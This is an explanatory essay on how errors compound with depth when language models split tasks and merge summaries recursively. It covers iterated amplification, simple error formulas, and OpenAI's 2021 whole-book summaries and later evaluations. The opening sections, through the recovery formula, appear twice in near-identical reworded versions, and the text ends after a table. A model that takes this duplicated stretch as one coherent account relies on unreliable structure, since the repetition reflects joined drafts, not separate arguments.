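# How errors grow with depth when language models split tasks and summarize recursively

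## Task trees and the arithmetic of compounding error

A large language model reads a text and writes a continuation of it. Each such exchange is a call, and the amount of text a call can take in is limited by the model's context window. When a task is too large for one call, a program can split it into parts, send each part to the model in a separate call, and combine the answers with further calls. If a part is still too large, the program can split it again. Researchers have used this method to summarize whole novels and to search through the possible continuations of a board game.

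Each layer of splitting adds calls. Any call can go wrong, and the calls above it have to work with what it returns. Elementary probability predicts that the final answer becomes less reliable as layers are added. The size of the drop depends on which calls the answer relies on and whether later calls can correct earlier mistakes.

### Decompose and respond

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) reduces the procedure to two operations, "decompose" and "respond". In its example, a model is given the task of writing a research report on climate change interventions. The model first decomposes the task by requesting a simpler one, a list of the most promising interventions. The same procedure runs on that request and may lead to a smaller question still, such as how effective it would be to reduce food waste. If the model can answer that question directly,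 it responds. The answer returns to the call that requested it, which can then make another request or use the answers it has received to write its own. Requests are made one at a time so that later ones can build on earlier answers.

A sub-task is a part split off from a larger task, and a sub-answer is the answer to it. The tasks form a task tree, with the original task (the root) at the top and the undivided pieces (the leaves) at the bottom. Every task in the tree is a node. A merge step is a call that turns several sub-answers into one answer. The levels of a tree are its layers of calls, including the leaves and the root, and a deeper tree has more levels.

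Splitting a long text into chunks requires no intelligence, so a program can do it. In hierarchical merging, the model summarizes each chunk, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and repeats this until one summary is left. The alternative is a single pass, in which the model gets the whole text in one call.

Splitting a task also causes lost context, which is information that the split puts out of a call's reach. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) analyse a model that can call itself on a sub-task. The parent call receives only the answer, without the working behind it. This keeps every context short, but the parent has no working to inspect when a sub-answer looks odd, and the call below may lack something that the rest of the task would have supplied. In an experiment on logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues restored some of this context by showing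 every call the original problem.

One reason to accept these errors is that long inputs make splitting unavoidable. Another is a theoretical argument for depth. Yang and colleagues prove that a model whose calls each see a context of limited size can, if calls may nest without limit, solve problems that take a conventional computer time exponential in that size. With a fixed number of levels, their guarantee covers only problems that need no more memory than that size, which a single running context with periodic summaries can already solve. The proof assumes that every call does exactly what the construction requires, so it does not show what happens when one call in a hundred fails.

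### Iterated amplification

The question matters especially for supervising AI. People train AI systems by demonstrating good answers or by judging the system's answers, and for some tasks nobody can do either. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Their proposal, iterated amplification, builds the training signal from questions that people can handle. A human expert breaks a hard question into sub-questions, gives these to copies of the current model and combines the sub-answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved model assists the expert in the next round.

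To compare two designs for a public transit system, for example, the human might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risk. Cost divides into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction divides into finding comparable projects and estimating what they cost. After enough rounds, the model's answer to a hard question depends on a very large number of easier ones, most of which no person has looked at. Nobody can check the result against the truth either, because the scheme is meant for questions whose true answers are unavailable. The errors therefore have to stay bounded as the answers build on each other, or later rounds will train the model on badly wrong answers.

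Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five toy problems with known answers. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated *k* times. The question splits into where the item lands after half the shuffles and where it lands from there after the other half. Accuracy was slightly lower on questions one level deeper, because the system needed several right answers from the level below. The small drop is encouraging, but a hand-written algorithm did the splitting and returned a question mark whenever the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. A committee evaluating a transit system has no such automatic check on its sub-answers.

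### Three formulas

Let *e* be the step error rate, the probability that one call gives a wrong answer when all its inputs are correct. Errors compound when each step adds its own errors to those it receives, so the total error grows. How fast it grows depends on what the final answer requires.

Take a question whose answer sits in a single chunk of a long document. The leaf call has to extract the fact and every merge step above has to pass it on, while mistakes elsewhere in the tree make no difference. If *d* calls lie on the path from that leaf to the root, the probability of a right answer is

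(1 − *e*)^*d*.

A grand total is a different matter, since one wrong subtotal anywhere spoils it. If all *N* calls in the tree must be right, the probability is

(1 − *e*)^*N*.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) derives a version of this for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) adds an upper bound of exp(−*eN*) on the probability that the whole is right. This bound depends only on the error rate times the number of calls, and once that product reaches about 0.7, the whole is more likely to be wrong than right.

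Both formulas fall towards zero as the number of calls grows. They leave out recovery, which is a later step giving a right answer although something it received was wrong. Let *c* be the probability of that, and *p* the probability that the answer is right so far. The next answer can be right in two ways: the call received something right and did not err, or it received something wrong and recovered. Hence

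*p*(next) = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Accuracy *p* levels off above zero, where the right answers lost at each step equal the right answers regained, *pe* = (1 − *p*)*c*, which gives *p* = *c*/(*c* + *e*). Each step multiplies the remaining gap from that level by 1 − *e* − *c*, so accuracy usually settles quickly.

Dziri and colleagues obtained the same recurrence as an upper bound on success, where *c* is the most that recovery can contribute. They thought it reasonable to assume that *c* is much smaller than *e*, because in multiplication a wrong intermediate result leads to the right product only by luck. I would not assume the same for merging without measuring it.

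## Task trees and the arithmetic of compounding error

A large language model reads a text and writes a continuation. Each such exchange, or call, can take in only a limited amount of text, called the model's context window. When a task is too large for one call, a program can split it into parts, give the model each part in a separate call, and use further calls to combine the answers. If a part is still too large, the program can split it again. Researchers have used this method to summarize whole novels and to search possible continuations of a board game.

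Each layer of splitting adds model calls. Any call can go wrong, and the calls above it have to work with its output. By elementary probability, the final answer should become less reliable as layers are added. The size of the drop depends on which calls the answer relies on and whether later calls can correct earlier mistakes.

### Decompose and respond

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reduces the procedure to two operations, "decompose" and "respond". In its example, the task is to write a research report on climate change interventions. The model first receives this task without any help and decomposes it by requesting a simpler one, a list of the most promising interventions. The same procedure then runs on that task and may lead to a still smaller question, such as how effective it would be to reduce food waste. If the model can answer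 that question directly, it responds, and the answer returns to the call that requested it. That call can then make another request or use the answers it has received to write its own. Each call makes its requests one at a time, so that later requests can build on earlier answers.

When a task is split, each part is a sub-task, and the answer to it is a sub-answer. Together the tasks form a task tree, with the original task (the root) at the top and the undivided pieces (the leaves) at the bottom. Every task in the tree is a node. A merge step is a call that combines several sub-answers into one answer. The levels of a tree are its layers of calls, including the root and the leaves, and a deeper tree has more levels.

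For long texts, the splitting can be purely mechanical. In hierarchical merging, a program cuts the text into chunks, and the model summarizes each chunk, then summarizes groups of those summaries, until one summary is left. The alternative is a single pass, in which the model gets the whole text in one call.

Splitting a task also hides information. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyses a model that can call itself on a sub-task, with only the answer returned to the parent call. This keeps every context short, but the parent can't inspect the working when a sub-answer looks odd, and the sub-call may lack information from the rest of the task. Lost context is information that a call can't see because the task was split. In an experiment on logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues restored some of it by showing every call the original problem.

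One reason to accept compounding error is that very long inputs can't be handled otherwise, but there is also a theoretical argument for depth. Yang and colleagues prove that if calls can nest without limit, a model whose calls each see a context of limited size can solve problems that take a conventional computer time exponential in that size. If the number of levels is fixed, the guarantee covers only problems that need no more memory than that size, and a single running context with periodic summaries can already solve those. The proof applies only when every call does exactly what the construction requires, so it doesn't cover the case where one call in a hundred fails to.

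### Iterated amplification

The question matters for supervising AI because people train AI systems by demonstrating good answers or judging the system's answers, and for some tasks nobody can do either. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. It proposes iterated amplification, which builds the training signal from questions that people can handle. A human expert breaks a hard question into sub-questions, gives these to copies of the current model and combines the sub-answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved model answers the sub-questions in the next round.

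To compare two designs for a public transit system, for example, the human might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risk. The cost question divides into construction, maintenance and so on, and the construction question divides into finding comparable projects and estimating what they cost. After enough rounds, the model's answer to a hard question depends on a very large number of easier answers, most of which no person has seen. Nobody can compare the final answer with the truth either, because the scheme is meant for cases where the truth is unavailable. So errors have to stay bounded as the answers build on each other, or later rounds will train the model on bad answers.

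Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five toy problems with known answers. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after *k* repetitions of a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items. This splits into finding where the item lands after half the repetitions, then finding where it lands from there after the other half. Accuracy on questions one level deeper was slightly lower, because the system needed several right answers from the level below. The small drop is encouraging, but a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, and it returned a question mark whenever the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, a check that someone comparing transit systems doesn't have.

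### Three formulas

Let *e* be the step error rate, the probability that one call gives a wrong answer when all its inputs are correct. Compounding is the growth in total error as each step adds its own errors to those it receives. How fast total error grows depends on what must be correct for the final answer to be correct.

Take a question whose answer sits in a single chunk of a long document. The leaf call has to extract the fact and every merge step above has to pass it on, while mistakes elsewhere in the tree make no difference. If *d* calls lie on the path from that leaf to the root, the probability of a right answer is

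(1 − *e*)^*d*.

A grand total is a different matter, since one wrong subtotal anywhere spoils it. If all *N* calls in the tree must be right, the probability is

(1 − *e*)^*N*.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues derive a version of this for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) adds that the probability that the whole is right is at most exp(−*eN*), where *e* is the error rate and *N* is the number of calls. This bound depends only on the product *eN*. Once that product reaches about 0.7, the whole is more likely to be wrong than right.

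Both formulas fall towards zero as the calls multiply. They leave out recovery, which is a later step giving a right answer although something it received was wrong. Let *c* be the probability of that, and *p* the probability that the answer is right so far. The next answer can be right in two ways: the call received something right and did not err, or it received something wrong and recovered. Hence

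*p*(next) = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

The share of right answers, *p*, levels off above zero, at the point where each step loses as many right answers as it regains. If a step turns a right answer wrong with probability *e* and a wrong answer right with probability *c*, this happens when *pe* = (1 − *p*)*c*, which gives *p* = *c*/(*c* + *e*). Each step multiplies the remaining distance from that level by 1 − *e* − *c*.

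Dziri and colleagues derived the same recurrence as an upper bound on success, where *c* is the most that recovery can contribute. They thought it reasonable to assume that *c* is much smaller than *e*, because in a task like multiplication a wrong intermediate result leads to the right product only by luck. Recovery may well be more likely in merging, because a merge step holds several sub-answers at once, and a conflict between two of them can expose the wrong one. How often that happens has to be measured.

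### The formulas at work

A tree with about 200 leaves, 20 first merges, 3 second merges and a root has roughly the shape of OpenAI's trees for whole books and takes 224 calls. If each call has a 1% chance of error, a path of four calls from leaf to root succeeds about 96% of the time, but all 224 calls succeed only about 11% of the time. For every call to succeed in nine trees out of ten, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 2,100.

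It is tempting to blame the low figure on depth, but most of the 224 calls are leaves, and the leaves are there however one merges them. Here are the same 200 leaves under three ways of merging, all at *e* = 1%:

| Merging | Levels | Calls | One path right | Every call right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 sub-answers at once | 2 | 201 | 98% | 13% |
| 20 merges, then 3, then the root | 4 | 224 | 96% | 11% |
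| In pairs | 9 | 399 | 91% | 2% |

Going from two levels to four loses two percentage points on either measure. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a much worse example, where reliability drops to 0.15 after one level of splitting, 0.003 after two and below one in ten million after three. Those figures correspond to three branches per node and leaves that are right only about 55% of the time. Each added level triples the number of leaves, so the task grows with the tree. For a fixed input, reliability falls more slowly with depth. But the table overstates the shallow tree's reliability because it uses the same error rate for every call, and a call that merges 200 sub-answers at once is very unlikely to be as accurate as one that merges two.

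With recovery, a worse model with *e* = 10% and *c* = 30% that starts from a right answer has a 90% chance of being right after one step, 84% after two and 80% after three, approaching a limit of 75%. Without recovery, the chance after three steps is 73%. An experiment would need a few hundred tasks to distinguish 73% from 80% with any confidence. After ten steps the predictions are 35% without recovery and 75% with it, which are much easier to tell apart, so shallow trees are a poor test of which formula is right.

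### Wrong statements and missing ones

So far, we have treated each answer as either right or wrong. But a summary can contain only true statements and still omit the one that matters, so Wu and colleagues had their labelers judge accuracy and coverage separately. They aimed for each call to shorten its text five- to tenfold, with less compression near the top of the tree. Four successive calls at fivefold compression would leave one word in 625, so most of the detail would be lost even if no call made an error.

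A single pass that ends in a summary of the same length drops just as much, but it does so with the whole text in context. A leaf call discards details before any call has processed the rest of the text. Wu and colleagues give the example of small hints of growing love or resentment scattered through a novel. Each hint is too minor for a chapter summary, but together they form a main theme. A merge step can't recover that theme from hints missing from its input, so for omissions *c* is close to zero unless another chunk repeats the information.

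By contrast, a merge step that leaves out a false detail removes an error, even if nothing in the call detected it. A deeper tree could therefore produce a summary with fewer false statements but worse coverage, and a single quality score would not show these two effects separately.

### What the formulas take for granted

The formulas hold only if errors are independent, the error rate is constant, and every error matters equally, and none of these conditions is quite true.

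*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of language models that work out value-added tax, calls errors in such systems "rarely independent", since a wrong classification can bias the jurisdiction, rate and exemption that follow from it. Where every step must be right, this kind of dependence can raise the success rate. If two calls each err 10% of the time, both are right in 81% of cases when the errors are independent, and in 90% when the errors always fall on the same cases. The independent case therefore does not seem to be an upper bound on success, as *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats it. That paper reasons that an error which makes the next step harder can only lower the success rate, but the chain has already failed at the first error. Shared errors are harmful because they remove the disagreement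 between sub-answers that would have made recovery possible.

It is no safer to assume a constant error rate. Leaf calls process the original text while merge steps process summaries, and a model may not be equally good at both. The rate can also change within one long context. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) add irrelevant text that accumulates from step to step to the recurrence with recovery. In their model, the error rate per step then rises towards that of a random guess, but it stays constant if each step receives only relevant text. This theorem applies to an idealized setting, but it favours splitting tasks.

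Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that some errors are more serious than others. They consider tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one by one. At an error rate of 1% per token, a text of 100 tokens should be fully correct 37% of the time, and a text of many pages almost never, yet models routinely write coherent pages. They suggest that only about 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive and that errors in the rest hardly matter, so they replace the single error rate with one for the decisive tokens and a much lower one for the others. They call this a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data. Even so, the idea applies to task trees. If the task is to find which of 200 chunks contains the largest number, most leaf calls can be somewhat wrong without changing the answer.

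### What a fair test needs

An experiment on depth has to add levels while keeping the input, model and output length the same. Comparing long books with short ones doesn't isolate depth, because longer books have deeper trees and are also harder to summarize. Output length matters because a shorter summary omits more, however the model produces it. The number of calls is also worth separating from depth. The VAT study does this by holding depth fixed at five dependent sub-tasks and varying how many workers share them.

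Someone also has to score every node against the source. A labeler who compares a merged summary only with the summaries below it will give full marks to a call that accurately repeats their errors. Dziri and colleagues classify errors in tasks where the correct value of every node is known. A local error is a wrong step taken from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct step taken from at least one wrong input. A restoration error is a faulty step that still yields the correct value. Scoring only the final answers would miss many errors. In one of their multiplication settings, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working.

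The last requirement is a comparison with a single pass, which can also propagate its mistakes. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, a wrong decisive token commits the model to a wrong course, and the text that follows is fluent and consistent with the error. A tree that loses accuracy at every level may therefore still be the better choice. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) argues formally that if the leaves and the merging are reliable, accuracy declines with depth in a controlled way and can still compare well with that of a direct call on an input far longer than the context window.

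Yang and colleagues come close to such a comparison in a test on four-by-four Go. They trained three copies of one small network, for the same number of updates, to decide whether a player can force a win. One copy worked recursively, one wrote out its reasoning in a single context, and one kept a single context but could erase and summarize. On positions like those in training, all three gave the right verdict at least 96% of the time, but the full search was correct in 92% of cases for the recursive copy, against 73% and 71% for the others. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, the figures for the full search were 38.5%, 1.0% and 5.6%. Recursion helped, but the recursive copy's accuracy still fell by more than half as the searches grew. The test cannot show whether depth or length caused that fall, because no position was searched twice with different numbers of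 levels.

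## OpenAI's summaries of whole books, 2021

In September 2021, a team at OpenAI published a model that could summarize a whole novel although it could read only a few pages at a time. The model was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its context window was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, while the books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words.

OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), presents the project as a test of human oversight. A person needed over 12 hours to read one of the books and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as a single sub-task took. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether people could train a model for the whole job while checking only small pieces of it. They concluded that errors at the lower levels compound at each merge and cause large errors at the root. The simplest formulas predict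 the same thing, which raises the question of how much of it the team measured.

### How the tree worked

A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, at paragraph breaks where possible. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens, then merged 10 to 13 of these summaries at a time into one of at most 192 tokens. Higher merges combined two to eight summaries into one of at most 384 tokens. An average book had four levels: about 200 passage summaries, 20 first merges, a few second merges, and one final merge. Only an occasional very long book needed more levels.

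*Romeo and Juliet* is short enough to summarize in three levels. The newsletter item *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, from Dynamically Typed, gives the word counts from OpenAI's demonstration page. The play's 25,433 words became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then seven totaling 692, then a final summary of 116. In the final summary, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, although in the play he buys it to kill himself. The mistake probably comes from his words to the poison, "go with me / To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee", which are ambiguous to anyone who has only the surrounding passage. If so, the error arose in a leaf call and remained through both merges.

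A passage from the middle of a book can be hard to follow on its own, so Wu and colleagues' program put earlier summaries from the same level in front of each passage. It included as many as would fit and dropped the oldest first. (The team also tried earlier passages in full, but that worked less well because the window was too short to make use of them.) A passage of 600 tokens and a summary of 128 leave about 1,300 of the window's 2,048 tokens free, enough for ten earlier summaries of the maximum length. Ten leaves are about 5% of an average book. If a character appears in the first chapter and returns in the thirtieth, the call that summarizes his return has no information about him unless he was mentioned in between. The first merges had even less room. Thirteen summaries of full length plus the answer take up 1,856 tokens, which leaves space for one earlier summary.

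### Training from the leaves up

One model made all the calls in a tree. Labelers first wrote summaries for it to imitate. Then they compared pairs of the model's own summaries, which took about a third as long per item as writing one. A reward model learned from these comparisons to predict which summary a labeler would prefer, and reinforcement learning trained the summarizer to write summaries that the reward model rated highly.

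The team started with the leaves, because nobody can usefully train a merge step on leaf summaries that make no sense. In the early rounds, the model practised only on the opening passages of books. When those summaries looked reasonable, the team added the first merge above them, and they call this merge and its leaves the first subtree. At that point the model could summarize entire books passably, and the team then trained it on calls from all over the tree. Throughout, the team rewarded each call separately, so a leaf summary scored well if it summarized its passage well, whether or not it contained the information needed for the merge above.

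The merge steps were trained on summaries written by the best model available at the time. Training then changed the model, so when it summarized a whole book, its merge steps received summaries unlike those they had trained on. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, a term that *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined for changes in a system's inputs that the system itself causes, as when a recommender's suggestions change the mix of people who use it. Leaf calls are affected least, because they summarize the book's original text and only the earlier summaries placed before it come from the model. The root's inputs differ most from those in training, so the step error rate could rise towards the root even if merging there were no harder in itself.

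The team did not measure the size of this effect, but they noticed that extra rounds of training on leaves improved the ratings of the first merges. Labelers judged a merge only against the summaries it had received, so greater accuracy in the leaf summaries could not directly raise its rating. Clearer inputs may have made merging easier, or practice on leaves may have made the model a better summarizer in general. If the first explanation is right, a step's error rate depends on the quality of its inputs even when they contain nothing false, and the compounding formulas do not account for this dependence.

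### The test on forty books

For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book website Goodreads, none of which GPT-3 could have seen in training. Each version of the model wrote three summaries per book. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

Over 5% of the best model's 120 summaries, perhaps half a dozen, scored 6, which according to OpenAI was about the average for a summary written by a person. Over 15% scored 5, but most scored 4 or less, and the average was well below the human one. The nonfiction books did better than the novels, and all six were among the eleven highest-rated books. Their trees worked the same way, so the number of levels wasn't the only thing that made a book hard.

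The three summaries of a book could also differ a good deal, even when the team turned off all randomness in the model's choice of words, because moving the boundaries between passages was enough to change the summary. Some of the errors in a given summary must therefore come from where those boundaries fell.

### Why whole books scored lower than their parts

The whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than the summaries from any single kind of sub-task. Wu and colleagues say this is unsurprising because the errors from every level end up in the final summary. That explanation may well be right, but the comparison can't establish it because the two sets of ratings measure different things.

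Labelers judged each sub-task only against the text that the model call had received, so a merge was not marked down for repeating an error from a lower level. Merge ratings therefore come close to measuring the errors made at each step, while the whole-book rating reflects the total error. Any damage below the root, even at a single level, will open a gap between the two.

The whole-book ratings were also lower than the leaf ratings. This would be better evidence for compounding if the leaf ratings were fair, because a book summary should be about as good as its leaf summaries when merging adds no errors. But the leaf ratings were probably too generous. A labeler who sees only a 600-token passage can't tell that a sentence means something different in the light of the whole chapter, or that a detail missing from the summary later identifies the murderer. Such errors exist before the first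 merge, so they would lower the rating of a book summary even in a tree of two levels.

The people who had read the books gave human summaries about 6 on average, so they were not simply harsher judges. Brevity alone should not have lowered the model's ratings much either, because labelers were told to judge a summary by how well it used its length. Wu and colleagues give no curve of error by level, which would require rating the summaries at every level against the book itself. The labelers who had spent 12 hours on a novel could have rated its lower-level summaries too.

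It is also unclear how well a single score can measure the quality of a long summary. In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had three crowdworkers rate the overall coherence of 100 machine-written book summaries from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.19 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 for short news summaries. Their ratings also correlated more with grammatical errors than with faults in the story, and hardly at all with abrupt changes of scene. OpenAI's labelers had more training and had read the books, and they agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better. With judges like that, an average over 40 books should be fairly stable, but it could still give too little weight to the faults that merging produces.

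The rule about direct inputs probably affected the model as well. If a merge step left out or corrected a false statement from below, a labeler would think it had omitted or distorted something, so repeating the statement was safer. Training therefore gave the model little reason to recover from errors it had received, except where the inputs visibly conflicted, and even then the labeler could not find out which version was true. The team writes that they would have liked labelers to consult the original text when the inputs were contradictory or confusing, but the short context window and the added complexity prevented this. Later experiments gave merge steps access to the source.

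### Questions about the story

A second test used question answering instead of ratings. NarrativeQA is a collection of questions about books and film scripts, with reference answers that people wrote from Wikipedia's plot summaries. Wu and colleagues gave their model's summaries, instead of the original text, to a separate question-answering model. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order.

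The question-answering model scored 18.47 when its only source was the final summary and 21.03 when it used the summaries from one level below the root, joined end to end. The last merge thus lowered the score by about 2.6 points. Three other measures of overlap also favoured the lower level. For comparison, reducing the summarizer from 175 billion to 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) lowered the score with summaries from that lower level by 4.0 points, to 17.01.

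This is the only place in the paper where two levels of the same trees are scored on the same test. The deeper output scores lower, but it is also shorter. On another collection of books, the joined summaries from below the root averaged 719 tokens, while a final summary could not exceed 384 and was usually closer to 192. A text two to four times as long will contain more answers even if the shorter one has no errors. A fair comparison would have allowed the final summary to be as long as the joined summaries from the level below. The 2.6 points are therefore an upper estimate of the loss from errors in the last merge, and the true loss could be close to zero.

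A system that searched the original text for relevant passages scored 32.0 on the same questions, with about a hundredth of the parameters. OpenAI had to amend its first claim about NarrativeQA after learning of this and other earlier work. The system was built to answer questions, so the gap between 21 and 32 does not measure how much information the summary trees lost, but it does show that a system with access to the books could find many of the answers there.

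### Training on the upper merges

More training near the root of the tree didn't help, which suggests that errors there were not a large part of the problem. The model trained only on first subtrees did about as well on whole books as the one trained on the full tree. It scored slightly higher on NarrativeQA (21.55 against 21.03). On BookSum, a collection of books with human-written summaries, its summaries shared more words with the human ones, though an automatic measure of similarity in meaning slightly favoured full-tree training. When the team trained a last large model on still more data from full trees, it was noticeably worse than the one before it.

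Wu and colleagues offer several possible reasons:

- They had done little to tune the training settings of the largest model, because each attempt was so expensive.
- The summaries that a merge receives get worse towards the root, and labelers agreed with each other less when they found the input summaries less coherent. The comparisons from the upper levels were therefore a noisier guide for training.
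- They may have chosen the wrong mix of calls. Only about a third of the practice in reinforcement learning was on leaves, whereas about nine in ten calls in a real book are leaf calls.

The drop in agreement suggests that errors can compound in training as well as in use. When leaf summaries are poor, people struggle to say which merge is better, the reward model is trained on their inconsistent choices, and the model never learns to merge summaries well. However, the paper gives no numbers for this drop, and the labelers who disagreed had also judged the coherence of the inputs, so a difficult passage might have caused both the disagreement and the low coherence ratings.

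The last reason has some support. The best full-tree model was better than the first-subtree model on higher merges but worse on the lower levels, and the two were about equal on whole books. The gain and the loss seem to have cancelled out, as one would expect if mistakes at the bottom travel to the top. This is a reason not to spend most of the effort on the final merges. But it can't explain why the last model did worse at every level. The team had no good hypothesis for that decline and could not rule out a bug in the training code or the randomness of reinforcement learning, so it would be unwise to treat the decline as evidence about depth.

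### What the leaf calls could not know

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The leaf call had only the passage, and produced a summary in which he asks for "her hand in marriage". The error came from lost context. The inference was sensible given the passage alone, and a better model might well have made the same one. A labeler who saw only that passage might also have accepted the summary.

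The earlier summaries at the front of each passage did not help when a clue was too small to have been included in them or came after the passage. In a detective novel, the importance of a detail often becomes clear only at the end, long after the leaf call has left it out. The same problem affects themes that build up from many slight hints. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to choose its own sub-tasks instead of following a fixed scheme for dividing the text, but they doubt that this would solve every such case.

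The model sometimes supplied missing context from memory. It identified Leia as Anakin Skywalker's daughter in *Star Wars* when the passage did not mention it. When the team replaced many of the names in *Harry Potter*, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. But its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the original trilogy. Because the model can draw on its memory of famous old books, they are an easier test of lost context than the forty new ones.

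The labelers' most common and most serious complaint was that the model confused characters. It attributed actions to the wrong people, got their relationships wrong, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or even of the author. Wu and colleagues blame unclear pronouns and long dialogues, and think that joining summaries probably made the confusion worse.

Two of the published summaries, both by the model trained on first subtrees, show this problem at the root. In Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost, while her best friend Mo survives. In the model's summary, Mo dies in the crash, but two paragraphs later she is at a wedding, sending a young man over to dance with her mother. In the summary of Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, the heroine's brother, Nana, dies of a heroin overdose twice, first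 under the name Buzz and then, in a car park, as a basketball player named Nana.

Conflicts like these give a merge step a chance to correct earlier errors, but the last call did not resolve them, even though they appeared in a text of under 200 words. The printed summaries illustrate particular scores (2 and 3 out of 7 in these cases), so they don't show how often this happened. They do suggest that, at least with a 2021 model, a merge step won't necessarily catch a contradiction just because both halves are in its input.

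Goyal and colleagues hired eleven crowdworkers to mark every break in coherence in 150 machine-written summaries. OpenAI's models wrote 110 of them, which were book summaries from the level below the root, and another system wrote the rest, which were film summaries. Across all 150, the annotators marked about 30 coherence errors per summary, in texts of 35 to 40 sentences. The count combines the marks of three annotators and includes minor faults. Most of the errors were characters who appear without introduction, references to events that the summary has not mentioned, and sudden changes of scene. For instance, a summary of *A Tale of Two Cities* follows Miss Manette's search for her father, then suddenly has Mr. Darnay on trial for treason, without explaining who he is or what has become of her.

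All of these are gaps where one piece meets another, which fits Wu and colleagues' complaint that their summaries often read like a list of events. When GPT-3 wrote stories freely, with no source to condense, it made almost no errors of this sort and mostly repeated itself, so it could introduce a character when it wrote straight through. This doesn't prove that merging causes the gaps, because a story need not cover a whole novel's plot in 35 sentences, and a single-pass summary might have had the same gaps. Goyal and colleagues had no single-pass summaries to compare, and they looked at only one level of OpenAI's trees, so they couldn't tell from their count whether another merge makes the gaps better or worse.

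### Passing the question down

Near the end of the appendix, Wu and colleagues describe a small trial that is more informative about lost context than most of the main results. In the ordinary tree, a leaf call's instructions don't say what the summary will be used for, so it keeps whatever seems important in the passage. For the trial, the team added a question from NarrativeQA to the instructions of every call. Each call was to answer the question from its text or, if it found no answer, to summarize whatever was relevant. The summarizer had not been trained for this.

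The team compared 100 of these trees with ordinary ones, using only the text at the root. When the question was passed down, they could answer 29 of the 100 questions correctly and another 8 partly or by inference. With ordinary summaries, they could answer 10 correctly and 12 partly or by inference. The difference between 29 and 10 is too large to explain by chance in a sample of this size.

Both conditions used the same method of splitting and merging. Only the instructions differed, and the number of correct answers nearly tripled. So for at least 19 of the 90 questions that the ordinary summaries failed to answer fully, the loss was not an unavoidable result of summarizing over four levels. The information was in the book and could survive every merge if each call was given the question. In terms of the formulas, the question made one particular fact more likely to get through all the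 calls between its leaf and the root. This would not help a reader who wants a good general summary, because that reader has no single question to pass down.

The authors graded the answers themselves and could probably tell which tree a text came from, since only one kind was meant to answer a question. They also found that a substantial share of the NarrativeQA items came with the wrong book, so some of the 100 questions were unanswerable and account for part of the 63 remaining failures. The method also takes more computation, because it has to run all of its 200 or so leaf calls again for each new question, whereas an ordinary tree processes the book once and its summary can be used for any number of questions.

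## Book and legal summaries with later models

OpenAI had to train its 2021 model to merge summaries. By 2023 a general-purpose model could merge them from a short prompt, and academic groups began to test the results. They found little sign that merging makes a summary less coherent and mixed evidence that it adds false statements. Omissions were common with every method.

### Merging and running summaries

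The main alternative to merging was a running summary, which the model started from the first chunk, updated after each later chunk, and shortened whenever it got too long. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize 100 books both ways. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, and all had come out within the previous year, so the model was unlikely to have memorized summaries of them.

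Four proofreaders marked every passage that confused them and wrote a question about it. They worked without the books, so they could judge only coherence, which is whether a summary makes sense on its own. A coherent summary can still be false. Chang and colleagues sorted the marks into eight types, shown here as errors per 100 sentences:

| Error | What is wrong | Merging | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
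| Entity omission | A person, place or object appears without the details needed to make sense of it | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Event omission | Key details of an event are missing | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Discontinuity | The time or point of view changes suddenly | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.0 | 1.4 |
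| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | The grammar, spelling or wording is faulty | 0.7 | 0.8 |

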